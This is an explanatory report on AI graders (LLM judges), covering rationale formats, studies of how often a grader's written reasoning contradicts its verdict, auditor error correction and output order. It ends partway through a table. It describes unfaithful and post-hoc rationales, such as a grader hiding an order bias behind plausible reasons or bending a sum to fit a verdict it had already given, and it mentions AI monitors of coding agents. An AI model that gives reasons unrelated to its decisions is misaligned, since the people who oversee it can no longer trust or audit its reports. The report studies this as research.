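# When an AI grader's reasoning and its verdict disagree

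## How an AI grader produces a rationale and a verdict

An AI grader is a language model that evaluates an answer or chooses between answers, usually ones written by another language model. The research literature mostly calls it an "LLM judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Most graders write some prose along with their decision. This prose, including any visible reasoning before the decision, is the *rationale*. The *verdict* is the decision itself, which can be a score, a yes or no, or a choice between answers. Sometimes the rationale supports a different verdict, gives no real grounds for the one beside it, or had little to do with how the grader reached it, even though it is natural to read the rationale as the reason for the verdict.

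AI graders became popular because human evaluation is slow and expensive. In an early systematic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They listed scalability and explanations as the method's two advantages. The explanations are an advantage only to the extent that they account for the verdicts.

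### Uses and formats

The most familiar use of AI graders is scoring benchmarks. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 separate criteria, too many to pay doctors to check for every new model. Graders also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where training pushes a model toward whatever earns a higher score, so a grader's errors can affect the behaviour of the model it grades. A newer use is monitoring. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the sessions of OpenAI's own coding agents after they end and passes suspicious cases to people.

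Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, set the three usual formats side by side:

- **Scoring one answer.** The grader gives a single answer a number, often from 1 to 10. This is cheap, but Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores can miss small differences and may shift when the grading model changes.
- **Comparing two answers.** The grader picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems under comparison.
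- **Checking rubric items.** The grader gets a list of criteria ("tells the user to call an ambulance") and decides for each whether the answer meets it.

Rubric verdicts must be combined into a single number before they can serve as a reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, which adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the sum of the positive weights. For example, if three criteria have weights 5, 3 and −2, where the negative weight marks a fault, an answer that meets the first criterion and commits the fault scores (5 − 2) / 8, or 0.375. One wrong yes or no changes the score, and the score includes nothing of what the grader wrote about each criterion.

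### Reward models with and without a rationale

The older kind of reward model grades an answer with only a number. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, and it learns to give that one the higher score. It writes no rationale that could contradict the score or help explain an odd one. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, argue that such models can rely too heavily on length or formatting. *Generative reward models*, which write an analysis and then a verdict, were partly a response to this. *RM-R1* (2025) also contrasts the two kinds, and says that number-only models often do well on benchmarks but are hard to interpret.

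Some designs fall in between. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "semi-scalar" models, which produce a written critique and a number alongside it, from fully generative ones, which write only a critique that a program then extracts the number from. The model in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) writes a rubric, an evaluation of each answer and a score out of 10, but a small extra component computes the actual reward from the model's internal activations just before each written score. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a grader whose reward is the log-probability it assigns to the verdict "A". Two such graders can both print "A" but give different rewards because one prefers it more strongly. In systems like these, the prose, the printed verdict and the number used in training are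 separate, and any two of them can disagree.

### One grading, step by step

In a shopping problem used by Zheng and colleagues, Benjamin buys 5 science-fiction novels at 20 dollars each, 3 history books at 30 dollars each and 2 philosophy books at 45 dollars each. The total is 100 + 90 + 90 = 280 dollars. Suppose a solution gets the three subtotals right but gives the total as 295 dollars, and a grader has to decide whether the solution is correct.

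Grading starts when software pastes the problem and the solution into a fixed prompt template, which also specifies the output format. Zheng and colleagues asked for a short explanation followed by a rating in double square brackets. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a line for "Reasoning" followed by one for "Score".

The model then generates its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the output and repeats. This process produces the rationale and then the verdict. At the verdict field, the model computes probabilities for "yes", "no" and every other token, and the software picks one.

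The last step is parsing. A short conventional program extracts the content of the verdict field, converts it to a number, such as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and discards the rest. If the field is missing or malformed, the parser reports an error. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, this happened in up to 3.8% of comparisons with the weaker graders and never with GPT-4. The parser does not report an error when a well-formed verdict contradicts the rationale above it.

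Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, have a compact notation for this. Write $\xi$ for the grader's input (the request, the answers and the evaluation criteria), $r$ for the rationale and $v$ for the verdict. The grader $\pi_\theta$ produces the two together:

$$(r, v) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \xi)$$

When the rationale comes first, the ordinary rules of probability split this into two factors:

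$$\pi_\theta(r, v \mid \xi) = \pi_\theta(r \mid \xi)\;\pi_\theta(v \mid \xi, r)$$

The verdict is certain to follow from the rationale only if the factor $\pi_\theta(v \mid \xi, r)$ puts all its weight on the verdict that $r$ supports, and nothing in the procedure ensures this. The rationale only changes the odds, though often by a lot. If a rationale ends with the conclusion that the total is wrong and the model still gives "yes" a probability of 3%, then about three in a hundred such gradings will contradict themselves. The verdict also depends on $\xi$ directly, so the length of an answer or its place in the prompt can affect the verdict even if $r$ doesn't mention it. Some graders give the verdict before the rationale, so the written rationale cannot have produced the verdict.

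Training does not automatically close the gap. Under *outcome-only training* the grader earns a reward when its verdict matches the correct one, $v^\star$, whatever its rationale says. The expected reward on a given input is

$$\pi_\theta(v^\star \mid \xi) = \sum_r \pi_\theta(r, v^\star \mid \xi)$$

which adds up the probability of every rationale that comes with the right verdict, sensible or absurd. Two graders can therefore earn the same reward while giving quite different reasons, as Sun and colleagues point out.

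GPT-4's grading of the shopping problem shows how a rationale and a verdict can go wrong together. Zheng and colleagues had it compare an answer of 115 dollars with one of 295. It first declared 295 correct, then worked out the three subtotals properly, but wrote that 100 + 90 + 90 makes 295. When asked to solve the problem on its own, it got 280. The verdict it had already given seems to have led GPT-4 to get the sum wrong, though a single transcript isn't enough to confirm this.

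### Four ways for a rationale and a verdict to come apart

Return to the solution with the total of 295. The right verdict is "incorrect". The table gives four invented gradings of it.

| Failure | Rationale | Verdict | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "100 + 90 + 90 is 280, so the total of 295 is wrong." | Correct | Reading the output |
| Unsupported verdict | "The solution could be more careful in places." | Incorrect | Reading the output |
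| Unfaithful rationale | "100 + 90 + 90 is 280, so the total of 295 is wrong." | Incorrect, but only because the prompt mentions that the solver is a weak student | An experiment on the input |
| Spurious correctness | "2 × 45 is 80, not 90, so the total is wrong." | Incorrect | A reference set of reasons |

A *mismatch* is either a *contradiction*, where the rationale supports a different verdict from the one given, or an *unsupported verdict*, where the rationale is too vague or incomplete to justify the verdict. A person can find both kinds by reading the rationale and verdict, and so can an *auditor*, a second model that checks only whether the rationale supports the verdict and does not regrade the answer. Zhang and colleagues gave their auditor the answer, the criterion, the rationale and the verdict. The number of mismatches found by such checks varies a good deal between graders and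 formats.

A mismatch between rationale and verdict is easier to define when the verdict is a yes or no than when it is a score. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro graded real high-school exam answers. One student had replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* (it should be sin 2*x*). In its rationale, the grader called this a major error but argued that the later steps still deserved credit. It awarded 11 points out of 14, where the human expert gave 2. The score was badly wrong under the rubric, but it fit the grader's argument for generosity, so an auditor checking whether the rationale supported the score could reasonably have passed it.

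An *unfaithful rationale* fits its verdict but does not state what produced it. Reading alone cannot expose one. In the table, its text is identical to that of the contradiction, and with the verdict "incorrect" it looks flawless. Finding one requires changing something in the input that ought not to matter and grading again. If the verdict flips when the remark about the weak student is removed, the remark affected the verdict and the rationale omitted it. Zheng and colleagues report a real case in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, once in each order. It preferred the first answer both times, and both times wrote that the winner was more detailed. Each rationale is plausible alone, but together they suggest that the order decided the verdict. One pair of gradings could also differ by chance, so a proper test needs many.

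*Spurious correctness* is a correct verdict supported by wrong or irrelevant reasons. The rationale can fit the verdict perfectly in these cases, so checking that the two agree is not enough. Sun and colleagues describe a grader comparing two answers about how long light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. One answer gave the correct 6.62 hours, and the other gave about five minutes because it divided by 3,600 instead of multiplying. The grader chose the right answer, but its rationale described the five-minute figure as factually correct and justified the choice largely by presentation. This rationale scored a perfect 1.000 on their measure of whether the stated reasons support the verdict, but only 0.232 on their measure of whether the reasons are valid.

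Catching such cases requires knowing what the good reasons are. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) split human annotators' explanations into separate short reasons and counted how many of them appeared in a grader's own list. In one example, two OpenAI models compared sets of advertisements that had to stay within 100 characters, and both picked the set that people preferred. o3 matched three of the four human reasons, including the broken length limit. The smaller o3-mini matched none and instead praised the emoji and the clear labels. The test can miss sound reasons that aren't on the human list, as Sun and colleagues point out. The categories overlap here, too. The test gives no credit for a reason stated only in general terms, so a correct but unsupported verdict will also score badly.

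### Measuring the verdicts themselves

The standard measures of a grader use only the verdict $v$. *Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match a reference, so it is only as reliable as that reference. The reference may be a computer check, a human label or, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the majority vote of three stronger models.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that two graders would reach by marking independently, each keeping its own overall proportion of passes, then

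$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), on legal question answering, reports a grader that agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. The grader passed 62.1% of the answers and the people passed 72.0%, so chance alone would give about 55.3% agreement, and kappa is roughly 0.74. Human experts sometimes agree with each other less than that. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), pairs of physicians judged medical answers against rubric items and agreed 75.6% of the time, for a kappa of 0.51.

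*Calibration* is how closely a grader's confidence matches its accuracy. If a grader is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Confidence may mean a number the grader writes out, the probability of the verdict token, or the share of repeated gradings that end in the same verdict. These three measures can differ.

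## How often rationales contradict verdicts

Counting contradictions requires reading a grader's rationales, while measuring its accuracy requires only its verdicts and a set of reference answers. A single benchmark can produce thousands of rationales, so researchers usually have an auditor read them. The rates they publish therefore depend partly on how good the auditor is.

### The auditing procedure

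Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used GPT-4o to audit graders that check whether a program meets its written requirement. For each grading, GPT-4o received the verdict (YES or NO) and the rationale, and chose one of three labels. "Consistent" means that the rationale supports the verdict. "Contradiction" means that it supports the opposite verdict, and in these cases GPT-4o also recorded whether the grader had given a NO with a favorable rationale or a YES with a critical one. "Unclear" means that the rationale is too vague or too mixed to justify the verdict, which is roughly the category of unsupported verdicts. GPT-4o added a confidence score and a short piece of evidence so that people could inspect its labels.

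Jin and Chen instructed the auditor not to judge the program itself. Suppose a grader of the shopping problem from the previous section writes that 295 dollars is the right total and gives the verdict "correct". Both are wrong, but they agree, so the proper label is "consistent". An auditor that redid the sum would flag this grading and count an ordinary grading error as a contradiction. The risk was considerable in this study because the auditor, GPT-4o, was also one of the graders. When it had to give a verdict and a short explanation, it rejected 74% of the correct programs in one benchmark. If it had regraded the programs while auditing, it would have disagreed with many sound verdicts.

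The auditor used by Zhang and colleagues saw the answer and the criterion as well as the verdict and the rationale. The extra context helps when a rationale mentions "the second step" without quoting it, but it also lets the auditor form its own opinion of the answer, which an auditor that sees only the verdict and the rationale can hardly do. Their auditor also counted vague rationales as inconsistent and did not label them separately, so its rates are not directly comparable with a count of contradictions alone.

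### Contradictions in code review

Jin and Chen took their programs from three benchmarks of short Python tasks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task came with a correct and a buggy version, for more than 1,400 programs in all. Five models graded them without running any code: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B.

Two of the prompts asked for a rationale. The "explain" prompt asked for a verdict followed by a brief explanation. The "full" prompt asked for a verdict and then, only if the verdict was NO, an explanation and a corrected program. Jin and Chen ran the corrected programs in a separate experiment to check the verdicts. Both prompts put the verdict first, so a contradiction here means that the model's explanation did not support the verdict it had just given.

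Jin and Chen count contradictions and unclear rationales together. The table converts some of these counts to approximate rates. Where it gives a range for the full prompt, the lower figure is a share of all gradings and the higher figure is a share of rejections.

| Grader | Benchmark | Inconsistent, explain prompt | Inconsistent, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 11 (3%) | 17 (5–6%) |
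| GPT-4o | MBPP | 10 (1%) | 17 (2%) |
| GPT-4o | QuixBugs | 3 (4%) | 5 (6–8%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 44 (13%) | 23 (7–11%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 141 (13–14%) | 97 (9–14%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | QuixBugs | 0 | 8 (10–17%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MBPP | 60 (6%) | 89 (8–11%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | QuixBugs | 4 (5%) | 16 (20–27%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | QuixBugs | 2 (3%) | 18 (23–33%) |

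At two programs per task, HumanEval's 164 tasks make 328 programs and QuixBugs's 40 make 80. For MBPP, the published error counts and error rates imply between 513 and 533 tasks, depending on the grader. Under the explain prompt, every grading should come with a rationale, so the rate of inconsistent rationales can be calculated over all programs, assuming the audit covered them all. Under the full prompt, only rejections should come with one. Gemini rejected about 211 of the 328 HumanEval programs under the full prompt, so its 23 inconsistent rationales are 7% of its gradings but 11% of its rejections. The true rate is probably between the two, because a model may write a rationale after a YES without being asked for one.

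In Jin and Chen's results for Gemini on MBPP, the share of inconsistent rationales among verdicts that called for one was about 14% under both prompts, although the raw count fell from 141 to 97 with the full prompt. GPT-4o's inconsistency rose by both measures. Across the three benchmarks it went from 24 inconsistent rationales to 39, or from 1.7% to about 3%, though with so few cases chance could account for a good part of the increase. The two open models had the largest jumps, on QuixBugs, but these are based on only 80 programs.

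A grader can have a low rate in this table and still be inaccurate. Under the explain prompt, GPT-4o rejected about 380 correct MBPP programs, and the auditor flagged 10 of its MBPP rationales in total. The auditor therefore accepted that the rationale supported the verdict in at least 370 of these wrong rejections.

Outright contradictions were rarer than the table suggests, since it includes unclear rationales. Over both prompts and all three benchmarks, the auditor found 61 contradictions for GPT-4o, 98 for Llama, 147 for Gemini and 158 for Mistral. That is roughly 2% to 5% of each model's gradings. The direction varied a lot:

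- In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the verdict rejected a program that the rationale approved.
- In 88% of Gemini's, the verdict accepted a program that the rationale faulted.
- Llama (73%) and Mistral (72%) leaned the same way as Gemini, and Claude was more balanced.

Jin and Chen suggest that richer prompts make GPT-4o's verdicts more conservative without leading it to give a concrete reason for rejection in its explanations. A simpler possibility is that the pattern reflects GPT-4o's high rejection rate. It rejected nearly nine in ten programs under these two prompts, so about the same share of its contradictions would be rejections even if contradictions occurred at random.

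Gemini's pattern is harder to explain. It accepted fewer than four in ten programs, yet those acceptances account for 88% of its contradictions. Its rationales contradicted about 12% of its acceptances and 1% of its rejections. Llama accepted only about 215 programs across both prompts, and in roughly a third of those cases it found fault with the program in its rationale. Someone who uses either model to review code and reads only the verdicts would miss these objections.

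### Other tasks and newer models

Comparable figures for other tasks are scarce. The most useful come from *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), in which twelve graders compared pairs of answers to everyday requests in seven languages. For each pair, the grader wrote a short rationale and then chose answer A, answer B or a tie.

The researchers used a natural language inference model, a small model that estimates whether one text implies another, to find the verdict that each rationale implied. The model estimated how strongly the rationale implied that A is better, that B is better, and that the two are equally good. The researchers counted the option with the highest estimate as the implied verdict. The implied verdict matched the grader's verdict 87% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78% for GPT-5 and 60% for Llama 3.1 8B.

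Measurement error probably explains much of the figure for GPT-5, which at face value would mean that more than a fifth of its rationales fail to support their verdicts. The same method matched human annotators' rationales to their own choices only 83% of the time. So Mikhailov and colleagues had people read 390 of the graders' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the request or the answers. The readers correctly identified the grader's verdict in about 86% of cases, could not tell in 7.7%, and inferred a different verdict in the remaining 7% or so. Some of these mismatches may be mild, such as a rationale that leans slightly toward A beside a verdict of a tie. Readers flagged reasoning that contradicted the rationale's own stated conclusion in only 1.8% of cases.

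Rationales often state their conclusion ("Response B is better because..."), so a checker could compare that sentence alone with the verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues tested this by deleting every sentence with an explicit word of preference or equality. Among rationales with any text left, agreement with the grader's verdict fell from 71% to 64%. The remaining text still usually pointed to the verdict, even though the deletion had also removed some real reasons.

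The newest graders in that audit, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were released in 2025. There seem to be no published contradiction rates for models released in late 2026.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) also reports contradictions but gives no rate. The researchers stress-tested graders on four benchmarks, including AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful multi-step tasks. In preliminary runs on AgentHarm, Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning frequently disagreed with the structured score it returned. The researchers did not see this in Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 or any other model they tried, and they replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5.

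It is unclear what "frequently" means here. Jin and Chen's auditor found inconsistent rationales in about 6% of the same model's MBPP gradings under the explain prompt. Few people would call that frequent, so the task or the output format may have affected the rate. The contrast with Opus and Haiku also suggests that one model's rate doesn't reliably predict the rates of others in its family.

Replacing a grader in this way could also bias published results. If researchers drop graders that visibly contradict themselves before the main experiment, the published numbers will describe only the graders that remain. The replacement, Opus 4.5, was also the least accurate of the four graders on transcripts that Dev and colleagues had edited to break the rules. It judged 11 of 16 correctly, while each of the others judged 14 correctly.

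### Scores that are too high for the errors named

Mao and colleagues describe four exam answers that Gemini 3 Pro scored far too generously. For two of them, its rationale identifies the student's key error. One is the trigonometry answer discussed earlier, and the other is about sequences. In the sequences answer, the student checked only the first few terms before concluding that a sequence was geometric, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both errors. It deducted one of the seven points for the first part and three of the seven for the second, giving a total of 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

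Here too an auditor would find little to flag, since the points add up and the rationale explains each deduction. The grader and the expert disagree about how many points to deduct for each error, which only the marking scheme can settle. Mao and colleagues conclude that the problem in these two cases is less in detecting errors than in deciding how much to deduct for them.

Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the wider results are consistent with them. Gemini's score was off by at least two points on 64 of the 224 student answers. The most common dispute, in 26 of those 64, was over how severely to penalise a mistake. A second human marker who regraded 50 answers was never off by that much.

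Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, deliberately created contradictions between rationales and scores. They had three open models list the errors in a text and then score it from 1 to 5. They then added a new error to the model's list, with maximum severity and a comment that it "completely compromises the quality of this text", and had the model score the text again. Depending on the model, the score stayed the same for 56% to 81% of stories and 29% to 76% of summaries.

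Some texts already had the lowest score and could not go lower. The models also had not written the added criticism, so these figures are weak evidence of how often contradictions arise in normal use. They do show that a score can fail to reflect even a devastating comment directly above it.

### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

Auditors miss some contradictions and raise false alarms about sound rationales. An auditor's *sensitivity*, $s$, is the share of real contradictions that it flags. Its *specificity*, $t$, is the share of the other gradings that it correctly leaves alone. If the true contradiction rate is $c$, the share of gradings that the auditor flags is

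$$f = s\,c + (1 - t)(1 - c)$$

The first term counts real contradictions and the second counts false alarms. When contradictions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than real ones. Suppose that 3% of gradings are contradictions and the auditor has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 1,000 gradings, the auditor flags 27 of the 30 contradictions and about 48 of the other 970 gradings. The flagged share is about 7.6%, two and a half times the true rate, and only 36% of the flags are real.

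If $s$ and $t$ are known, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

$$c = \frac{f + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

In the example, this gives (0.0755 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03, which is the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the auditor labels contradictory and unclear rationales separately, the correction needs a fuller table of how often the auditor gives each label to each true kind of case.

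Jin and Chen don't report GPT-4o's sensitivity or specificity as an auditor, so correcting for its errors could change their rates substantially. With contradictory and unclear rationales treated as one category, Gemini's 13.4% on HumanEval under the explain prompt would fall to about 10% if GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It would fall to about 4% if both were 90%.

The same calculation doesn't work for GPT-4o on MBPP. The auditor flagged only 1% of its gradings, so a specificity of 95% would imply a negative rate. Specificity on those rationales must have been about 99% or higher. That figure can't be assumed for the other graders, because here GPT-4o was auditing its own rationales. It may interpret its own writing more accurately, or flag it less readily. The auditor could therefore account for some of the gap between GPT-4o's 1% and Gemini's 13% to 14% on MBPP.

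The reliability of an automatic check can vary widely from one grader to another. Mikhailov and colleagues found that theirs agreed with human readers on 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales but only 54% of those by Qwen3-32B, an open model, with a few dozen rationales in each group. A grader's rank on this check therefore depends partly on how easily the check can interpret its prose. The check performed so badly in Yoruba that the researchers excluded the language. It picked response A as the winner for all 13 human-written Yoruba rationales that said response B was the best in every respect.

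The automatic check's errors also raised the overall failure rate. Among verdicts that disagreed with human preferences, the check failed to recover the grader's verdict from 30% of rationales, while human readers failed on 13%.

Estimating $s$ and $t$ requires hand-labelled gradings, preferably a separate set for each grader. A small random sample would contain very few contradictions, so it makes sense to add cases that the auditor flagged and reweight the sample afterwards. An easier way to estimate sensitivity is to take gradings that people have confirmed as consistent, reverse their verdicts and count how many the auditor catches. Contradictions made this way are probably more blatant than natural ones, so the estimate is likely to be too high.

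### How well models detect unsupported reasoning

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) used planted errors of this kind to test a related skill, judging whether the steps in a chain of reasoning follow from one another. They took 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a language model rewrite one middle step of each so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini then either judged one particular step or searched the whole solution for the error. The same tests on the unaltered solutions gave the false-alarm rates.

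| Model | One step: detected | One step: false alarms | Whole solution: detected | Whole solution: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 40% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate for errors in single steps, but it also flagged nearly a third of the correct steps. On whole solutions, each of the three models reported an error in at least 40% of the flawless cases. The models were also worse at locating errors than at detecting them, and o4-mini, the best of the three, found the exact step 68% of the time.

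If 3% of gradings truly contained a contradiction, an auditor with o4-mini's single-step figures would flag about 13% of gradings, and about a fifth of those flags would be correct. With o4-mini's whole-solution figures, it would flag 42%, and only one flag in fifteen would be correct. Comparing a short rationale with a YES or NO ought to be much easier than checking a long derivation, and judging by GPT-4o's 1% on MBPP, false alarms can be far rarer when the rationale is short. The *C2-Faith* figures are more relevant to long rationales, where the auditor must follow an argument over many steps.

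Mittal and Arike also tested whether models notice missing reasoning, which is closer to the problem of unsupported verdicts. They deleted between 10% and 70% of a solution's middle steps and asked models to score its completeness from 0 to 4. At 70% deletion, the models' average scores were still between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference average of 2.2. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which was given the full solution and the deleted steps. GPT-4.1 was also one of the three models tested, and no human checked the reference scores, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but all three models scored too generously at every level of deletion. If auditors treat rationales the same way, they will pass many that leave out the reasons for the verdict, and published counts of unsupported verdicts may be too low even where counts of contradictions are too high.

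## Scoring before or after the rationale

Whether a rationale matches its verdict depends partly on which of them the grader writes first. The graders in Jin and Chen's audit of code reviews gave the verdict first, while graders that check rubric items commonly write the explanation first. When the verdict comes first, the rationale depends on it and not the other way round:

$$\pi_\theta(v, r \mid \xi) = \pi_\theta(v \mid \xi)\;\pi_\theta(r \mid \xi, v)$$

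The grader now picks a verdict from the input alone, then writes a rationale with that verdict already on the page.

Either order can lead to grading errors. The shopping solution gives a total of 295 dollars, but the right total is 280. A grader that writes its rationale first may add 100 + 90 + 90 wrongly, get 295 and pass the solution, even if it would have rejected the solution without attempting the sum. A grader that gives its verdict first avoids that mistake, but it can't use a correct sum either. If it has already written "correct" and then gets 280, it must contradict itself or distort the sum, as GPT-4 seems to have done with this problem.

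A rationale written after the verdict can also hide the grader's doubt. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that such a rationale reflects only the chosen verdict. If the grader gave "correct" a probability of 55% and "incorrect" 45%, the rationale may still defend "correct" with no sign that the probabilities were close. The researchers suggest generating a separate rationale for each possible verdict, but did not test this.

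The order matters less for a reasoning model, because it may write a long analysis before its formal output begins. Even a verdict-first output can then be based on that analysis.

### An experiment with three output orders

In the most detailed test of output order, Zhang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, to answer medical and scientific questions, using a grader's rubric verdicts as the reward. The grader was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored each trained model on two test sets per field.

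By default, the grader checked one criterion per call and wrote a rationale followed by "true" or "false". Zhang and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. They put the verdict first, dropped the rationale, replaced true/false with a rating from 0 to 10, or had the grader check all the criteria in one call. Two trained models, two graders and four test sets give 16 comparisons of the resulting models. They measured grading quality in only eight settings because they compared the verdicts by field, not by test set.

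Putting the verdict first produced the best trained model in 12 of the 16 comparisons, including two ties. For each grader, the table averages the published test scores (0 to 100) over the eight comparisons and counts ties for both sides.

| Output order | Qwen2.5-3B: average score | Qwen2.5-3B: best in | GPT-OSS-20B: average score | GPT-OSS-20B: best in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale, then verdict | 34.1 | 0 of 8 | 35.2 | 3 of 8 |
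| Verdict only | 34.9 | 1 of 8 | 35.0 | 2 of 8 |
| Verdict, then rationale | 35.9 | 8 of 8 | 35.3 | 4 of 8 |

Nearly all of the benefit was with the weaker grader. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate rationale can anchor a less capable grader's verdict, and that putting the verdict first prevents this. GPT-OSS-20B presumably writes better rationales. It is also a reasoning model, so in every condition it may have analysed the answer before writing its verdict or rationale.

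Tied rewards give some indirect support for the anchoring explanation. With the 3B grader, the rationale-first order produced the fewest ties in all four settings. In one medical setting, 36.3% of answer pairs tied, compared with 43.7% when the verdict came first. Yet this order trained the worst models on average, even though more distinct rewards should help training. One possible reason is that some of the extra distinctions were noise, with similar answers getting different verdicts because the grader happened to write different rationales.

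The "verdict only" row is harder to explain. Text written after a verdict cannot change the reward, so grading with the verdict first should produce the same rewards as grading with no rationale, apart from any effect of the prompt. The verdict-first prompt asks for a brief justification, while the other asks for an empty field. The one-point gap for the 3B grader must come from that difference in wording, from reasoning before the output, or from chance.

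A further run used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both the grader and the model being trained. The verdict-first order scored higher on three of four test sets, but by less than a point each time, and scored 3.5 points lower on the fourth. Its average was about half a point below the rationale-first order's. The evidence for putting the verdict first is therefore fairly good for one small grader and weak for the other two.

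The verdict-first order had the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings. The grader was more lenient with this order than with the rationale-first order, making fewer unfair deductions but giving more undeserved credit. The auditor also found higher agreement between rationale and verdict with the verdict-first order in seven of the eight settings.

### Ratings and batched criteria

True/false verdicts agreed with their rationales more often than ratings did, again in seven of eight settings. The audit may account for some of the difference. A "false" verdict passes if the rationale identifies one missing requirement, but a rating has to match the degree of success the rationale describes, so it can fail in more ways.

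Although ratings agreed less with their rationales, training on them produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B. Ratings also reduced the number of tied pairs in every setting, which matters because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward.

This comparison may also mix a change in format with a change in order. The rating template that Zhang and colleagues print puts the score before the explanation, while their default true/false template puts the explanation first. If the graders followed these templates, they gave their verdict first in the rating condition. Going by the results on order, that should have raised agreement, so the rating format could lower agreement by more than the comparison suggests.

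Checking all the criteria in one call saves money but lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. With the 3B grader, agreement between rationales and verdicts fell substantially, and the grader passed more criteria at every position in the list, especially early and in the middle. With GPT-OSS-20B, agreement rose in some settings and fell in others. Training with batched grading produced the better model in only six of 16 comparisons.

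### Why more agreement need not mean better reasons

Zhang and colleagues treat higher agreement as a sign of better judgment, but it means something different in each order. Let $s(r, v)$ be 1 if rationale $r$ supports verdict $v$ and 0 otherwise. The expected agreement of a verdict-first grader is

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid \xi) \sum_r \pi_\theta(r \mid \xi, v)\, s(r, v)$$

If the grader can write a supporting rationale for any verdict, the inner sum is always 1, so the total is 1 whatever the verdict probabilities are. A grader that picked "correct" or "incorrect" by tossing a coin would have perfect agreement and be right half the time. Agreement measures how well the grader can defend a decision it has already made when the verdict comes first. If the rationale comes first, agreement measures whether the verdict follows from the analysis, which is closer to what most readers would assume.

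Language models can be much better at justifying a score than at choosing one. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B score student essays on traits such as organisation and word choice. Its agreement with human markers was only about 0.40 on quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. They then gave the same model the human scores, which often differed from its own, and asked it to explain them. An automated evaluation rated these explanations as more coherent, accurate, complete and specific than the ones the model had written for its own scores.

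Graders fitting their rationales to their verdicts can't fully explain Zhang and colleagues' result, because accuracy also rose in most settings. Verdict-first graders also sometimes give rationales that don't match their verdicts, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did in its inconsistent code reviews. Even so, a higher agreement rate after a change of order is poor evidence that the grader's reasons have improved. Comparing published rates is also risky when one study put the verdict first and another put it last.

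### Output order in trained graders

The graders in these rubric experiments were off-the-shelf models. Do, Ryu and Lee also trained their own grader, RaDME, in two versions, one that gives the score first and one that gives the rationale first. They had Llama 3.1 70B write a one-sentence rationale for each human score on about 13,000 essays, then trained T5-large, a much smaller model with 770 million parameters, to produce both the score and the rationale.

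| Training output | Agreement with human scores, averaged over traits | Averaged over essay topics |
|---|---|---|
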